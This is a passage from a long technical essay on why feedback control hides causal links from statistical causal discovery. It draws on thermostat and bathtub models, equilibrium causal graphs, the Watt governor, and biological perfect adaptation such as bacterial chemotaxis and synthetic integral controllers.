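A longer run would reveal one of the links in Kennaway's loop, the one between P and D. He treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because unrelated signals of this kind often produce correlations of that size in a run of 1,000 seconds. The run has a million readings, but neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so it amounts to only about 1,900 independent observations. The correlation of 0.043 between P and D falls below his threshold but is real. It matches the value derived from the algebra, and in a run four times as long it would be nearly four standard errors from zero.

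With unlimited data, a discovery algorithm would infer the wrong graph. It would find that D depends on both O and P, which are independent of each other but become dependent once you know D. This is the pattern of a common effect, so the algorithm would draw arrows from O and P into D. In the heated house, it would conclude that the furnace and the indoor temperature cause the weather.

Mutual information doesn't solve the problem either, at least for values recorded at the same moment. In Kennaway's simulation the disturbance is Gaussian and the loop is linear, so O and P have a joint Gaussian distribution. Their correlation is zero, which makes them independent, and their mutual information is therefore zero too.

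Comparing values at different moments is more promising. Commenters on *Causality does not imply correlation* objected that the current depends on how the voltage changes over time, not on the voltage at that instant, so we should look for a relationship between the two histories. Kennaway answered that this works if you already suspect that one variable is the derivative of the other, but that you would have no reason to suspect it from the raw correlations, especially if the readings are far apart.

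His reply underrates time lags. The covariance between a variable now and its rate of change a time t later is the slope of the variable's autocovariance at t, a standard result that appears in *Asymptotic normality of high level-large time crossings of a Gaussian process* (2017). This slope is zero at t = 0 but generally not elsewhere. For example, if the correlation between the output's values at two times falls off as exp(−t²/2), then the correlation between the output now and the controlled variable a time t later is t × exp(−t²/2), which reaches 0.61 at t = 1. Kennaway reports that lagged correlations in his loop were also close to zero, probably because the lags were so short. At t = 0.01, the correlation in the example is only 0.01.

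Time-lagged methods do find part of the loop in practice. The widely used method PCMCI tests whether the past of one variable helps to predict another after accounting for the rest of the recorded past. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) reports a trial of PCMCI on records from a working mill, where the strongest links it found were mostly between a controller and its own measurement one time step apart. We should expect this because an integral controller's next output is its present output plus a multiple of the error, so those two values predict it exactly.

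The effects on the controlled variable are harder to detect. *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) describes a simulated plant in which controllers hold the acidity and level of a tank steady. In one set of 50 runs, the acidity set point was constant and a varying flow of acid was the disturbance. PCMCI+, a later version of PCMCI, never detected the effect of the acid flow on acidity, and the paper's own method detected it in only some runs. Both methods consistently found the links inside the controllers. The paper attributes the missed detections to the strong influence of past acidity on present acidity, which makes the effect of the flow negligible by comparison. Because the controllers were working in every run, the results don't show how much of the difficulty was due to control.

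*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, but for an easier task. The benchmark simulates batch production and tests whether methods can find the direct causes of an outcome such as product quality. Putting one of those causes under integral control made little difference to how well PCMCI+ and two other methods performed. However, Ziletti removes the disturbance from the list of candidates whenever the controller is on, because the loop may leave no dependence to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the link that Kennaway expects to disappear.

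A controller complicates experiments as well as passive observation. If you put a candle next to a thermostat, the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat responds to the candle's heat by turning the furnace down. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a candle detector in the furnace. If you try to set the controlled variable directly, the controller opposes a weak attempt as it would any other disturbance, while a strong attempt pushes the system into a state from which we may learn little about how it normally works.

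Mazaheri and colleagues suggest intervening on several variables at once. In their example, suppressing gene A has no effect on gene C because gene B compensates. If you fix the activity of B first, suppressing A does change C. Likewise, if you hold the furnace at a constant output, the indoor temperature starts to change with the weather. Their proofs cover only graphs without cycles, and the investigator must be able to fix the compensating variable. Kennaway instead recommends leaving the controller connected and looking for a variable that stays constant when a disturbance should change it.

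## The view that causes differ with the time scale

Kennaway and the defenders of faithfulness disagree about how often a causal link fails to show up in data, but both assume that the heated house has one true causal graph, with an arrow from the furnace to the indoor temperature. Other researchers think a system can have one causal graph while it is adjusting and another once it has settled. They call the second graph, which relates the values that the variables settle at, an equilibrium causal model. On this view, a graph with no arrow from the furnace to the temperature could be right for daily figures and wrong for readings taken every minute.

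### Causal ordering

The equations of physics don't usually show which quantities are causes. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and you can rearrange it to put any of them on the left. In the early 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that causes are the variables you can solve for first. If a gas is in a sealed container in a heat bath, the container fixes its volume and the bath fixes its temperature, so these two determine the pressure. If the container has a movable piston with a weight on top, the weight fixes the pressure instead, and pressure and temperature determine the volume.

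Iwasaki (1988) describes the procedure in *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure*. You begin with as many equations as unknowns, each describing a separate mechanism. You find the smallest groups of equations that you can solve on their own, substitute the solutions into the remaining equations, and repeat. A variable's direct causes are the variables in its equation that you had already solved for. You need to know which variables appear in each equation, but not the exact formulas. You also need to know which variables are set from outside, so the method requires some causal knowledge to begin with.

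### The bathtub

Iwasaki's example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The tap sets the inflow, a valve sets the drain size, and three equations describe the rest:

pressure = c × depth

outflow = drain size × pressure

outflow = inflow (once the tub has settled)

Only the last equation has a single unknown, so we solve for the outflow first. The second equation then gives the pressure, and the first gives the depth. The causal order is inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, with another arrow from drain size to pressure.

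This describes the lasting effects correctly, although it looks backwards. Suppose water flows in at 10 litres a minute and the tub settles with 20 litres in it. If you double the drain size, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute. The water level then falls, and the pressure with it, until the tub holds 10 litres and the outflow is back to 10 litres a minute. The drain size therefore has a lasting effect on the depth but not on the outflow.

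For a tub that is still filling or emptying, we replace the last equation with a differential one:

rate of change of depth = inflow − outflow

The present depth now counts as given, because it depends on what has already happened. It determines the pressure, and the pressure and the drain size together determine the outflow. The inflow and outflow then determine how fast the depth changes, and so what it will be later.

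| Pair | While the depth is changing | Once the tub has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow and outflow | No direct arrow | Inflow → outflow |
| Drain size and outflow | Drain size → outflow | No arrow |
| Drain size and pressure | No direct arrow | Drain size → pressure |
| Pressure and outflow | Pressure → outflow | Outflow → pressure |
| Depth and pressure | Depth → pressure | Pressure → depth |

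Iwasaki calls the change from the first graph to the second "equilibrating". Dash (2003) divides it into three steps in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*. First, you set the depth's rate of change to zero, which turns the differential equation back into outflow = inflow. Next, you delete the rule that calculates later depths from the rate of change. Then you solve the equations again to find the new order.

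The procedure requires a variable that regulates itself. Substituting the other equations into the differential equation shows that the depth affects its own rate of change, because deeper water drains faster. If a pump removed water at a fixed rate instead, the equation outflow = inflow would generally have no solution, and the tub would overflow or run dry.

A system can have more than two graphs, because some parts of it settle sooner than others. Dash finds four correct equilibrium graphs for the bathtub, each for a different time scale. Weinberger adds in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that the time scale can change which variables count as set from outside. For example, someone studying a few harvests can treat the climate as given, but someone studying agriculture over much longer periods may not be able to.

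### The settled house

The same procedure works for a house with integral control, where dO/dt = k(R − P) and P = O + D. At equilibrium, dO/dt is zero, so the first equation gives the indoor temperature, P = R. The second then gives the furnace's output, O = P − D. The equilibrium graph has an arrow from the reference to the indoor temperature, and arrows from the indoor temperature and the weather to the output. No arrow leads from the furnace or the weather to the indoor temperature.

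If the owner never changes the reference, the indoor temperature never varies, and the data can show only the connection between weather and output. The discovery algorithms kept only that connection when run on the winter's data. Their graph wasn't a mistake if we judge it by how the house behaves from day to day.

### The Watt governor

Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, a device for regulating steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle carrying two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the throttle so less steam gets in. The engine's speed is the controlled variable, the steam is the output, and the load, such as the number of looms the engine drives, is the disturbance.

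While the engine's speed is changing, it determines the angle of the arms, which determines the steam. The steam and the load then determine the engine's acceleration. Once the engine has settled, its acceleration is zero, so the turning force from the steam must equal the force needed to drive the load. The load therefore determines the steam, the steam determines the angle of the arms, and the angle determines the speed, so several arrows have reversed, as in the bathtub.

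Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that the governor doesn't keep the engine at a constant speed under varying loads, although textbooks often describe it that way. A heavier load needs more steam, which requires lower arms, which require a slower engine. The drop in speed is the error that any proportional controller leaves.

Weinberger calls the effect of load on speed fairly weak, because the settled speed varies inversely with the square root of the load. The square root alone wouldn't make the effect weak, since doubling the load would still slow the engine by 29%. In the textbook derivation he follows, the speed varies inversely with the square root of the sum of the load and a constant. This constant is larger when the gain is higher, meaning that the throttle responds more strongly to the arms, so a high gain keeps the speed nearly steady. If the constant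 is nine times the original load, doubling the load slows the engine by less than 5%.

For Weinberger, the governor's achievement is to match steam to load, just as the bathtub matches its outflow to its inflow. He thinks viewing systems this way helps predict which interventions will have lasting effects. For example, widening a busy road often fails to reduce congestion, because easier driving attracts more traffic until the road is full again. The traffic matches people's demand for travel, so a congestion charge, which reduces demand, works better.

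Weinberger's argument corrects a common description of the governor, but matching the load doesn't rule out holding the speed steady. An integral controller does both. Once the temperature in the house has settled, the heat matches the weather and the temperature equals the reference. Weinberger agrees that integral controllers, such as cruise control, can return a variable to the same value under different loads. His argument therefore doesn't affect Kennaway's main example.

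The governor's behaviour doesn't single out any speed as its target. We can write its rule as steam = k(R − speed) + b, where b is the steam supplied when the speed equals R. If we raise R by 1 and lower b by k, the engine behaves exactly as before. An integral controller settles at R under every load it can handle, which requires it to keep track of its accumulated error. Weinberger concludes that integral controllers have a set point in a sense that the governor doesn't.

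### Transitivity instead of cancellation

In 2023, Weinberger used the governor to argue that controlled systems don't violate faithfulness in the way the birth control pill does. Suppose a loom jams and briefly increases the load. A chain of effects leads from the jam to the engine's speed 100 steps later, but the governor has corrected the speed by then, so the jam and the later speed are uncorrelated, as in Zhang and Spirtes's thermostat example.

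Weinberger classes this as a failure of transitivity, in which A affects B and B affects C, but A makes no difference to C. Such a failure doesn't require two cancelling paths, so the measure-zero argument doesn't apply. He expects these failures to be widespread, because the effect of a push dies out even in a pendulum with some friction.

Weinberger nevertheless thinks these failures of faithfulness are harmless. The dynamic graph correctly describes the engine just after the jam, and the equilibrium graph does so later. Faithfulness fails only when someone applies the dynamic graph after the engine has settled. He even suggests that causal inference depends on such failures, because if every small disturbance had lasting effects, we couldn't describe a complex system with a few variables.

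The lost dependence is usually very weak rather than exactly zero. If you pour an extra litre into the original bathtub, the excess shrinks by a constant proportion each minute. After 20 minutes, about a twentieth of a millilitre is left, which is too little to measure. In a linear system like this, transitivity therefore fails only in practice. That is enough for Weinberger's point about measure zero, because the excess eventually becomes undetectable whatever the size of the drain.

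His account also covers only disturbances that have ended. If a loom is permanently added to the engine's load, the governed engine settles at a different speed. With integral control, it would return to its original speed. Blom and Mooij study this property, called perfect adaptation.

### Interventions that break the loop

The strongest objection to equilibrium graphs is that they can wrongly predict the effects of interventions. If you hold the bathtub's depth constant by adding or removing water, the outflow depends on that depth and on the drain size, and no longer has to equal the flow from the tap. But the equilibrium graph has no arrow from depth to outflow, so it implies that fixing the depth won't change the outflow. Tineke Blom, Joris Mooij and a colleague concluded in 2021 that such graphs "lack any obvious causal interpretation".

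Dash showed that the problem is general. There are two ways to get a graph for a system in which someone holds a variable fixed. You can fix the variable in the dynamic graph and then let the system settle, or you can start with the equilibrium graph and delete the arrows into the variable. Dash proved that these don't always give the same graph. When the graphs differ, only the first describes the experiment.

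Heating the gas under a weighted piston, for example, raises the piston but has no lasting effect on the pressure, which only has to support the weight. If you then pin the piston in place, the equilibrium graph still implies that heating won't affect the pressure, but doubling the absolute temperature now doubles the pressure.

Worse can happen if someone uses the equilibrium graph to choose an intervention. In that graph, a greater upward force on the piston goes with a higher gas pressure and therefore a lower piston. Someone who wants to lower the piston might therefore push up on it with a constant force greater than the weight. Because the force no longer falls as the piston rises, the piston flies out of the cylinder. If the piston's height stood for the amount of cancer in a group of patients, as Dash asks readers to imagine, an intervention meant to reduce the cancer would increase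 it.

In *Intervening and Letting Go* (2021), Weinberger replies that you can let go of a variable as well as fix it, in this case by pulling out the pin. The graph for a free piston can't predict what happens when you insert the pin, and the graph for a pinned piston has the same problem when you remove it, though each is right about its own arrangement. Weinberger thinks it is arbitrary to reject only the free-piston graph, and that Dash was wrong to expect the two procedures to agree, because pinning the piston creates a different equilibrium.

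The reply depends on the free piston's graph correctly showing that pressure affects volume. Weinberger admits that it is hard to find an action that indisputably counts as an intervention on the settled pressure. Adding weight is the obvious candidate, but the weight first pushes the piston down, which reduces the volume and raises the pressure. He therefore argues indirectly that pressure affects volume. The weight alone sets the pressure, while temperature changes the volume that goes with a given pressure, so temperature must be altering an effect of pressure on volume.

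Even if the two graphs are equally legitimate, the equilibrium graph is less safe to use. Weinberger concedes that it doesn't indicate which variables you mustn't hold fixed. The dynamic graph does, because it shows the feedback loop that fixing a variable would break. But someone who only has data from after the system has settled doesn't have the dynamic graph.

Dash tested this with a simulated gas, taking one set of readings at the start of each run and another after the piston had settled. The standard discovery algorithm tended to recover the dynamic graph from the first set and the equilibrium graph from the second. The amount of noise strongly affected how often it got the whole graph right, but on average it got fewer than one connection wrong. In the bathtub simulation, the algorithm recovered each of the four equilibrium graphs in turn as Dash lengthened the time step. In *Learning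 Causal Models That Make Correct Manipulation Predictions With Time Series Data*, Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel (2010) conclude that most existing discovery algorithms are unreliable for predicting the effects of manipulations.

The owner of the heated house has the same problem. The equilibrium graph correctly shows that the weather has no lasting effect on the indoor temperature while the thermostat is working. But it also wrongly implies that the house will stay at 20 degrees if the owner switches the furnace off.

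### Systems that never settle

Some of Kennaway's examples, including the controller whose disturbances are too fast for it, never reach equilibrium. An equilibrium graph doesn't apply to them, so Weinberger would advise using the dynamic graph. But under integral control, the furnace's output and the indoor temperature are still uncorrelated at each moment, even though the dynamic graph has an arrow from one to the other.

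If you draw a separate copy of each variable for every moment, you can see why the furnace's output is uncorrelated with the room's temperature even though it affects it. More heat makes the room warmer. But when the furnace's output is high, the weather has recently been cold and is probably still cold, which makes the room cooler. The covariance between output and temperature is var(O) + cov(O, D), where O is the furnace's output and D is the weather's effect on the room's temperature. Under integral control, these two terms sum to exactly zero.

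This is a cancellation between two paths, one of which goes through past weather. Weinberger's claim that control doesn't involve cancellation is therefore right about the jammed loom but wrong about Kennaway's loop. The measure-zero argument doesn't show that the cancellation is unlikely, because it happens at any gain for which the loop is stable. Choosing the right time scale explains a lot of the missing dependence, but not the part that comes from this cancellation.

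### Graphs with cycles

The problem may instead lie in the rule against causal cycles. *Functional Robustness* (Boone, 2019) defends this diagnosis against the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who blames a failure of modularity. A system is modular if you can disrupt one causal relationship in it without altering the others. Mitchell estimates that removing genes from an animal produces little or no visible change in up to 30% of cases. She suggests that the remaining genes sometimes reorganise to compensate, which would violate modularity.

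Boone replies that researchers may have missed the change. One strain of genetically altered mice passed a long series of tests and seemed normal. Then the researchers made the mice swim and noticed that their fur stayed wet longer than usual.

Real compensation usually takes time. A spider that has just lost a leg walks badly, and only later adjusts how it uses the others. The missing leg's contribution is visible before the adjustment, so the system was modular after all. According to Boone, the spider instead violates the assumption that causes never run in a circle.

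Boone's evidence from neurons also supports the idea that causes differ with the time scale. Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, keep firing in bursts when a toxin blocks their sodium current, because their potassium current falls as well. They also fire in bursts in mice that have lacked a sodium channel gene since before birth, but over this longer period the main compensation is a larger calcium current.

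Boone still thinks that robust systems tend to violate faithfulness, so allowing cycles doesn't solve the problem. Weinberger attributes a stronger claim to a later paper by Boone, that homeostatic systems violate the ban on cycles rather than faithfulness. Weinberger finds this claim plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what a cycle means and the meaning of faithfulness changes when d-separation has to be redefined.

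In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) interpret cycles in causal graphs by deriving causal models from differential equations at equilibrium. A model of the settled bathtub along these lines uses outflow = inflow as the equation for the depth, because the depth adjusts until the two are equal. The depth then affects the pressure, the pressure affects the outflow, and the outflow affects the depth. If someone fixes the depth, we delete its equation, and the remaining equations correctly give the outflow as drain size × pressure.

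But this graph has an arrow from drain size to outflow, although the two are independent in data from settled tubs. When Kennaway asked in a 2013 online discussion whether his control loop counted as path cancellation, a commenter made the general point that in models with cycles, the graph that predicts interventions can differ from the graph that matches the independences in the data. Whether faithfulness fails therefore depends on which graph is meant. For the settled bathtub, only the graph with a cycle correctly predicts what happens when you fix the depth, and only the graph without one matches the independences.

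### What the three views disagree about

Some of the dispute is about words. If Kennaway, Dash and Weinberger all had the equations for the heated house, they would predict the same daily figures and expect the house to get cold after the owner switched off the furnace. Kennaway would say that the figures violate faithfulness, because he would compare them with a graph in which the furnace heats the room. Weinberger would compare them with the equilibrium graph and find no violation. Similarly, Weinberger and Dash agree about what happens to the piston with and without its pin, and differ mainly over whether a graph that covers only one case should be called adequate.

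Defenders of faithfulness usually make the factual claim that causally connected variables rarely show no statistical dependence. Weinberger (2023) agrees with Kennaway that such failures of faithfulness are not rare but, unlike him, holds that they do no harm if the causal graph suits the time scale.

The views also differ on what someone can conclude from the daily figures alone. A researcher who assumes faithfulness would conclude that the furnace doesn't affect the indoor temperature. Kennaway would say that methods based on faithfulness can't be used here. Weinberger would allow the conclusion that the furnace has no lasting effect while the feedback loop is intact, but the figures don't show whether there is a loop. They would look the same for a deep, unheated cellar, where switching off the furnace wouldn't change the temperature.

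## Biology: how exactly do organisms hold variables steady?

Defenders of faithfulness think a cause and its effect are almost never exactly independent, while Andersen predicted that evolution would often make them so. To judge between them, we need to know how close to independent these variables are in real organisms, and whether the independence comes from finely matched parameters or from how the parts are connected. If it comes from the connections, it should survive large changes in the parameters.

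### How a bacterium adapts

The best-studied example is the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as an amino acid is rising, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep moving toward higher concentrations, a behavior called chemotaxis.

If you mix extra attractant evenly into the water, the cell has no gradient to climb. It tumbles less at first, but within minutes it tumbles about as often as before, although the attractant is still there. An exact return to the original rate is called perfect adaptation. Biocircuits' course chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that adaptation lets the cell detect gradients across five orders of magnitude of background concentration. A steady tumbling rate is therefore useful mainly because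 it leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change.

Receptors on the cell's surface switch between an active state, which causes tumbling, and an inactive one. Attractant makes the active state less likely, and methyl groups on the receptors make it more likely. The enzyme CheR attaches these methyl groups, and the enzyme CheB removes them.

Earlier models assumed that the reaction rates depended on the attractant in just the way needed to cancel its effect. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that doesn't need this. CheR works at full speed all the time, and CheB acts only on active receptors. Let P be the number of active receptors, which is the controlled variable, and let O be the amount of methylation. Then

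dO/dt = V_R − V_B × P/(K + P)

where V_R and V_B are the maximum speeds of CheR and CheB, and K describes how readily CheB binds. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the level at which the system settles:

P = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The attractant, which is the disturbance, doesn't appear in this formula. If V_B is three times V_R, the number of active receptors, P, settles at K/2 whatever the attractant concentration. Adding attractant deactivates some receptors, which leaves fewer for CheB to act on, so methylation builds up until P returns to K/2. Doubling V_R would move the resting level to 2K, but the cell would still adapt.

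Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral control is built into this model. It is easiest to see in a linear version from *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2025), rewritten here with the same letters:

dP/dt = O − (1 − c)P + D

dO/dt = 1 − cP

The second equation can be written as dO/dt = c(1/c − P), which describes an integral controller with gain c and reference 1/c. If c is 0.5, P settles at 2. When attractant changes D from 0 to −0.4, O rises from 1 to 1.4 and P returns to 2. Methylation therefore follows the attractant, just as fuel use follows the weather. By Kennaway's argument, methylation is uncorrelated with receptor activity, even though each directly affects the other.

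Yi and colleagues also argue that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control. But in any stable linear system that adapts perfectly, some weighted sum of the internal variables changes at a rate equal to the error, even if the adaptation depends on finely tuned parameters. Finding an integral in the equations therefore doesn't show that the adaptation is robust. To test that, we also have to change the parameters and see whether the system still adapts.

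### Changing the parameters

Barkai and Leibler did this in a computer simulation of a more detailed model. They took a version that adapted almost perfectly and randomly doubled or halved every parameter. More than 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, although their adaptation times varied widely.

In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the prediction in living cells by changing the concentrations of the proteins involved. To vary one of these, the enzyme CheR, they engineered bacteria to produce it in amounts they could control with a chemical, then added a saturating dose of attractant. Biocircuits gives values read off the paper's graphs. Precision compares how often the bacteria tumble before the attractant is added and after they adapt, with 1 meaning the two are equal.

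| CheR, relative to normal | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 13 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| 4.5 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

Over a 14-fold range of CheR levels, the tumbling rate more than tripled and adaptation became about 22 times faster, but its precision stayed around 1. This is strong evidence against fine tuning. In simulations from *Data-driven quantification of robustness and sensitivity of cell signaling networks* (2013), a fine-tuned model of chemotaxis adapted perfectly only within a very narrow range of protein levels, while models of Barkai and Leibler's type were much more robust.

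The experiment is weaker evidence that adaptation is exact. Precision averages 0.97, but individual values are off by up to 18%, so a real error of several per cent could easily go unnoticed.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that adaptation is exact. In *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu analysed a fuller model and derived six conditions for perfect adaptation. One is that the ratio between the rate at which CheR adds a methyl group and the rate at which CheB removes it must be the same at every level of methylation. Exact adaptation still requires some rates to match, even though the total amounts of the enzymes can vary. Near-perfect adaptation holds over a much wider range of parameter values, and Mello and Tu think this is essential to explaining why real bacteria are so robust.

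Better measurements support them. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) used fluorescent proteins to follow the signalling inside the cells. For every attractant they tested, adaptation became less precise as the concentration rose, probably because the receptors were running out of places to attach methyl groups. Similarly, a furnace already at full power can't compensate when the weather gets colder. In *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis*, a strain with only one type of receptor also adapted imprecisely, because CheR's speed depended strongly on how many methyl groups were already attached. The simple model assumes a constant speed.

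Natural selection against such errors may be weak. In simulations by Neumann and colleagues, precision could fall to about 60% with little effect on how fast cells climbed a gradient, although they gathered less tightly at the top. Neumann and colleagues even suggest that poor adaptation to serine and cysteine could be useful, because it may stop the bacteria from gathering where these amino acids are concentrated enough to slow their growth.

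### Integral controllers built in living cells

In natural cells, researchers have to infer the controller from its behaviour. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues built a controller in *E. coli*, so they knew its design (*A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, 2019).

The controller uses two proteins, Z₁ and Z₂, that inactivate each other in pairs. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ, and Z₁ switches on production of the controlled protein, P. The controlled protein in turn causes the cell to make Z₂ at a rate θP. Each inactivation removes one molecule of each kind, so it doesn't affect the difference between them:

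d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θP

The surplus of Z₁ over Z₂ is therefore the accumulated error, and P settles at μ/θ.

This assumes that the two proteins disappear only by inactivating each other. As *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* explains, integral control generally requires a molecule that the cell removes at a rate independent of how much of it there is. Growth violates this requirement. When a cell grows and divides, it dilutes its proteins, so each loses a fixed proportion δ of its amount per unit of time:

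d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θP − δ(Z₁ − Z₂)

P now settles at (μ − δ(Z₁ − Z₂))/θ. Suppose μ is 100, θ is 1 and δ is 0.1. If a disturbance requires the surplus, Z₁ − Z₂, to rise from 20 to 60, P falls from 98 to 94. The integral leaks, so at steady state the controller behaves like a proportional one with a gain of θ/δ.

A leak also makes the correlation between output and controlled variable differ from the exact zero that Kennaway found. For an integral controller with a constant reference, gain k and leak δ, the correlation is −(δ/k) × σ_O/σ_P. In his simulated loop, k was 100 and the output varied about 23 times as much as the controlled variable. A leak of 1% of the gain would therefore change the correlation from 0 to about −0.23 if the variances stayed roughly the same.

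Aoki and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing very stable proteins, which were lost mainly through dilution. They then switched on an enzyme that destroys the controlled protein. Without feedback, the protein's level fell by more than 40% in most conditions. With feedback, it showed "virtually no change" after a short dip. In a second version, the circuit controlled an enzyme the cells needed to grow. Cooling the cells from 37 to 30 degrees slowed their growth significantly without feedback, but not with it.

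This worked only over about a threefold range of protein levels. Outside that range there was a clear error, though always a smaller one than without feedback. The circuit also controlled the average across many cells rather than the level in each cell, and individual cells tended to vary more with feedback than without it. That variation shrank when the destructive enzyme was on. A researcher comparing averages would therefore conclude that the enzyme had no effect, but one comparing whole distributions could detect it, because protein levels can still depend statistically on the enzyme when their average adapts perfectly.

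In 2022, Timothy Frei and colleagues built a controller of the same kind in mammalian cells. Adding proportional feedback reduced the variation between cells while keeping the adaptation.

### Blood calcium and moving set points

Blood calcium in dairy cows shows how far a tightly regulated variable can move under a heavy load. Ten litres of a cow's first milk contain about 23 grams of calcium, roughly nine times as much as all her blood plasma. The normal plasma level is about 2.1 to 2.5 millimoles per litre. In a 2011 survey of American herds by Timothy Reinhardt and colleagues, around half of the cows that had calved before had levels below 2.0 within two days of calving again.

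Most cows recover from low blood calcium within a few days. Low calcium triggers the release of parathyroid hormone, which draws calcium from bone and makes the kidneys produce more of the active form of vitamin D. This makes the gut absorb more calcium. In a 2002 model by Hana El-Samad, Jesse Goff and Mustafa Khammash, the hormone responds to the current gap between blood calcium and its set point, while the level of active vitamin D reflects that gap added up over time. Together they act as a proportional-integral controller.

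Measuring a cow's blood calcium every few hours around calving would make the effect of milk production obvious, but someone who measured it monthly might conclude that there was no effect. The effect is even clearer in cows whose calcium control fails, because they develop milk fever and can die without extra calcium.

Set points can also move. During a fever, the body regulates its temperature around a higher set point, so someone at 37.5°C may shiver and feel cold. Heat production and body temperature then rise together, revealing a correlation that good control had hidden.

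In bacteria, the resting level of receptor activity depends on the amount of CheR, as the table shows. Barkai and Leibler point out that a cell could slowly change its resting activity by changing the amount of CheR, while still adapting to attractant within minutes. Cells contain few CheR molecules, so even genetically identical bacteria differ by chance in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt. In the model, these two properties vary together, as earlier experiments had found. A controlled variable can therefore be nearly independent of its disturbances but clearly depend on whatever sets its reference.

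### Genes whose loss changes little

Geneticists often remove a gene to learn what it does, but Mitchell pointed out that this may have little visible effect. In yeast, removing any one of about 80% of the genes has no obvious effect in a rich growth medium. But when Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions in 2008, they found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth. This supports Boone's reply that researchers may have missed the effect.

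In other cases the organism compensates. The zebrafish gene *egfl7* helps form blood vessels. Andrea Rossi and colleagues reported in 2015 that temporarily blocking the gene's product caused severe vessel defects, while most fish with a mutated copy of the gene looked normal. The blocking treatment had less effect on the mutants than on ordinary fish, so it wasn't simply toxic. Emilins, a group of related genes, were more active in the mutants but not in the treated fish. Supplying emilins to the treated fish reduced their defects.

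Later work in zebrafish and mouse cells by Mohamed El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) suggests that the mutants' compensation was triggered by the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, rather than by a problem detected in their blood vessels. A mutated gene often produces faulty messenger RNA, and when the cell breaks it down, related genes become more active. Mutants that made no messenger RNA from the gene didn't compensate and had more severe defects, although they lacked the protein just as completely.

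This mechanism responds to broken-down RNA, whether or not the blood vessels are impaired, whereas a thermostat responds to the temperature it controls. The mechanism has no controlled variable, reference or error, so it isn't feedback control of the vessels. The mutation harms the vessels by one route and protects them by another, which hides the gene's effect in the same way that the birth control pill's two effects on thrombosis hide each other. Nothing adjusts the protection until it matches the harm, so we should expect them to cancel only approximately.

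Researchers can expose the hidden effect by also disabling the emilins, as Mazaheri and colleagues recommend for compensating genes in general. Another experiment could test for feedback by restoring the missing function while leaving the faulty RNA in place. A controller would then stop compensating, but a response to RNA breakdown would continue.

### A graphical test for perfect adaptation

These cases took years of experiments to understand. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) shows how to find perfect adaptation from a system's equations without simulating them.

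Causal ordering produces one graph for the system while it is changing and another for its equilibrium. If a path leads from a stimulus to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable responds to the stimulus and then returns to its original value. In the bathtub, for example, a path leads from drain size to outflow only while the water level is changing.

Another of their examples is a viral infection. The body produces cells that the virus can infect, and infected cells stimulate an immune response, E, which kills them. If I is the number of infected cells,

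dE/dt = (aI − d)E

where a is how strongly infected cells stimulate the response and d is how fast it fades. At equilibrium I = d/a, however fast the body produces new target cells. With the values in Blom and Mooij's simulation, infected cells settle at 2.5 units. Raising the production of target cells from 1.6 to 2.0 increases the immune response by about 73% and leaves the infected cells at 2.5.

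Dividing the equation by E shows that the logarithm of the immune response accumulates the error in I, so this is a form of integral control. The number of infected cells stays constant in this model because the immune response grows when the number is above a certain level and fades when it is below, even though keeping that number constant is not the immune system's function.

The test assumes that the system settles, and that a path in the first graph always produces at least a temporary response. Blom and Mooij acknowledge that the second assumption is a kind of faithfulness. It is much weaker than assuming that lasting effects never vanish, because it rules out only cancellation that is exact from the start.

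The test can also miss cases. In one three-part chemical network, a stimulus raises a substance's production and removal in equal proportion. The substance adapts perfectly, but the test detects this only after someone rewrites the equations in terms of the ratio of two variables.

Blom and Mooij's second test uses equilibrium data from an experiment. Suppose you change how a variable responds to its causes, such as by widening the bathtub's drain, which changes how outflow depends on pressure. The system is capable of perfect adaptation if that variable's equilibrium value stays the same, or if the experiment changes another variable that is not downstream of it in the equilibrium graph. The test requires knowing exactly which mechanism the experiment altered, and assuming that the alteration has every lasting effect the causal ordering allows. Researchers who have to learn the equilibrium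 graph from data must also assume that the data are faithful to it.

### Reversed arrows in a protein pathway

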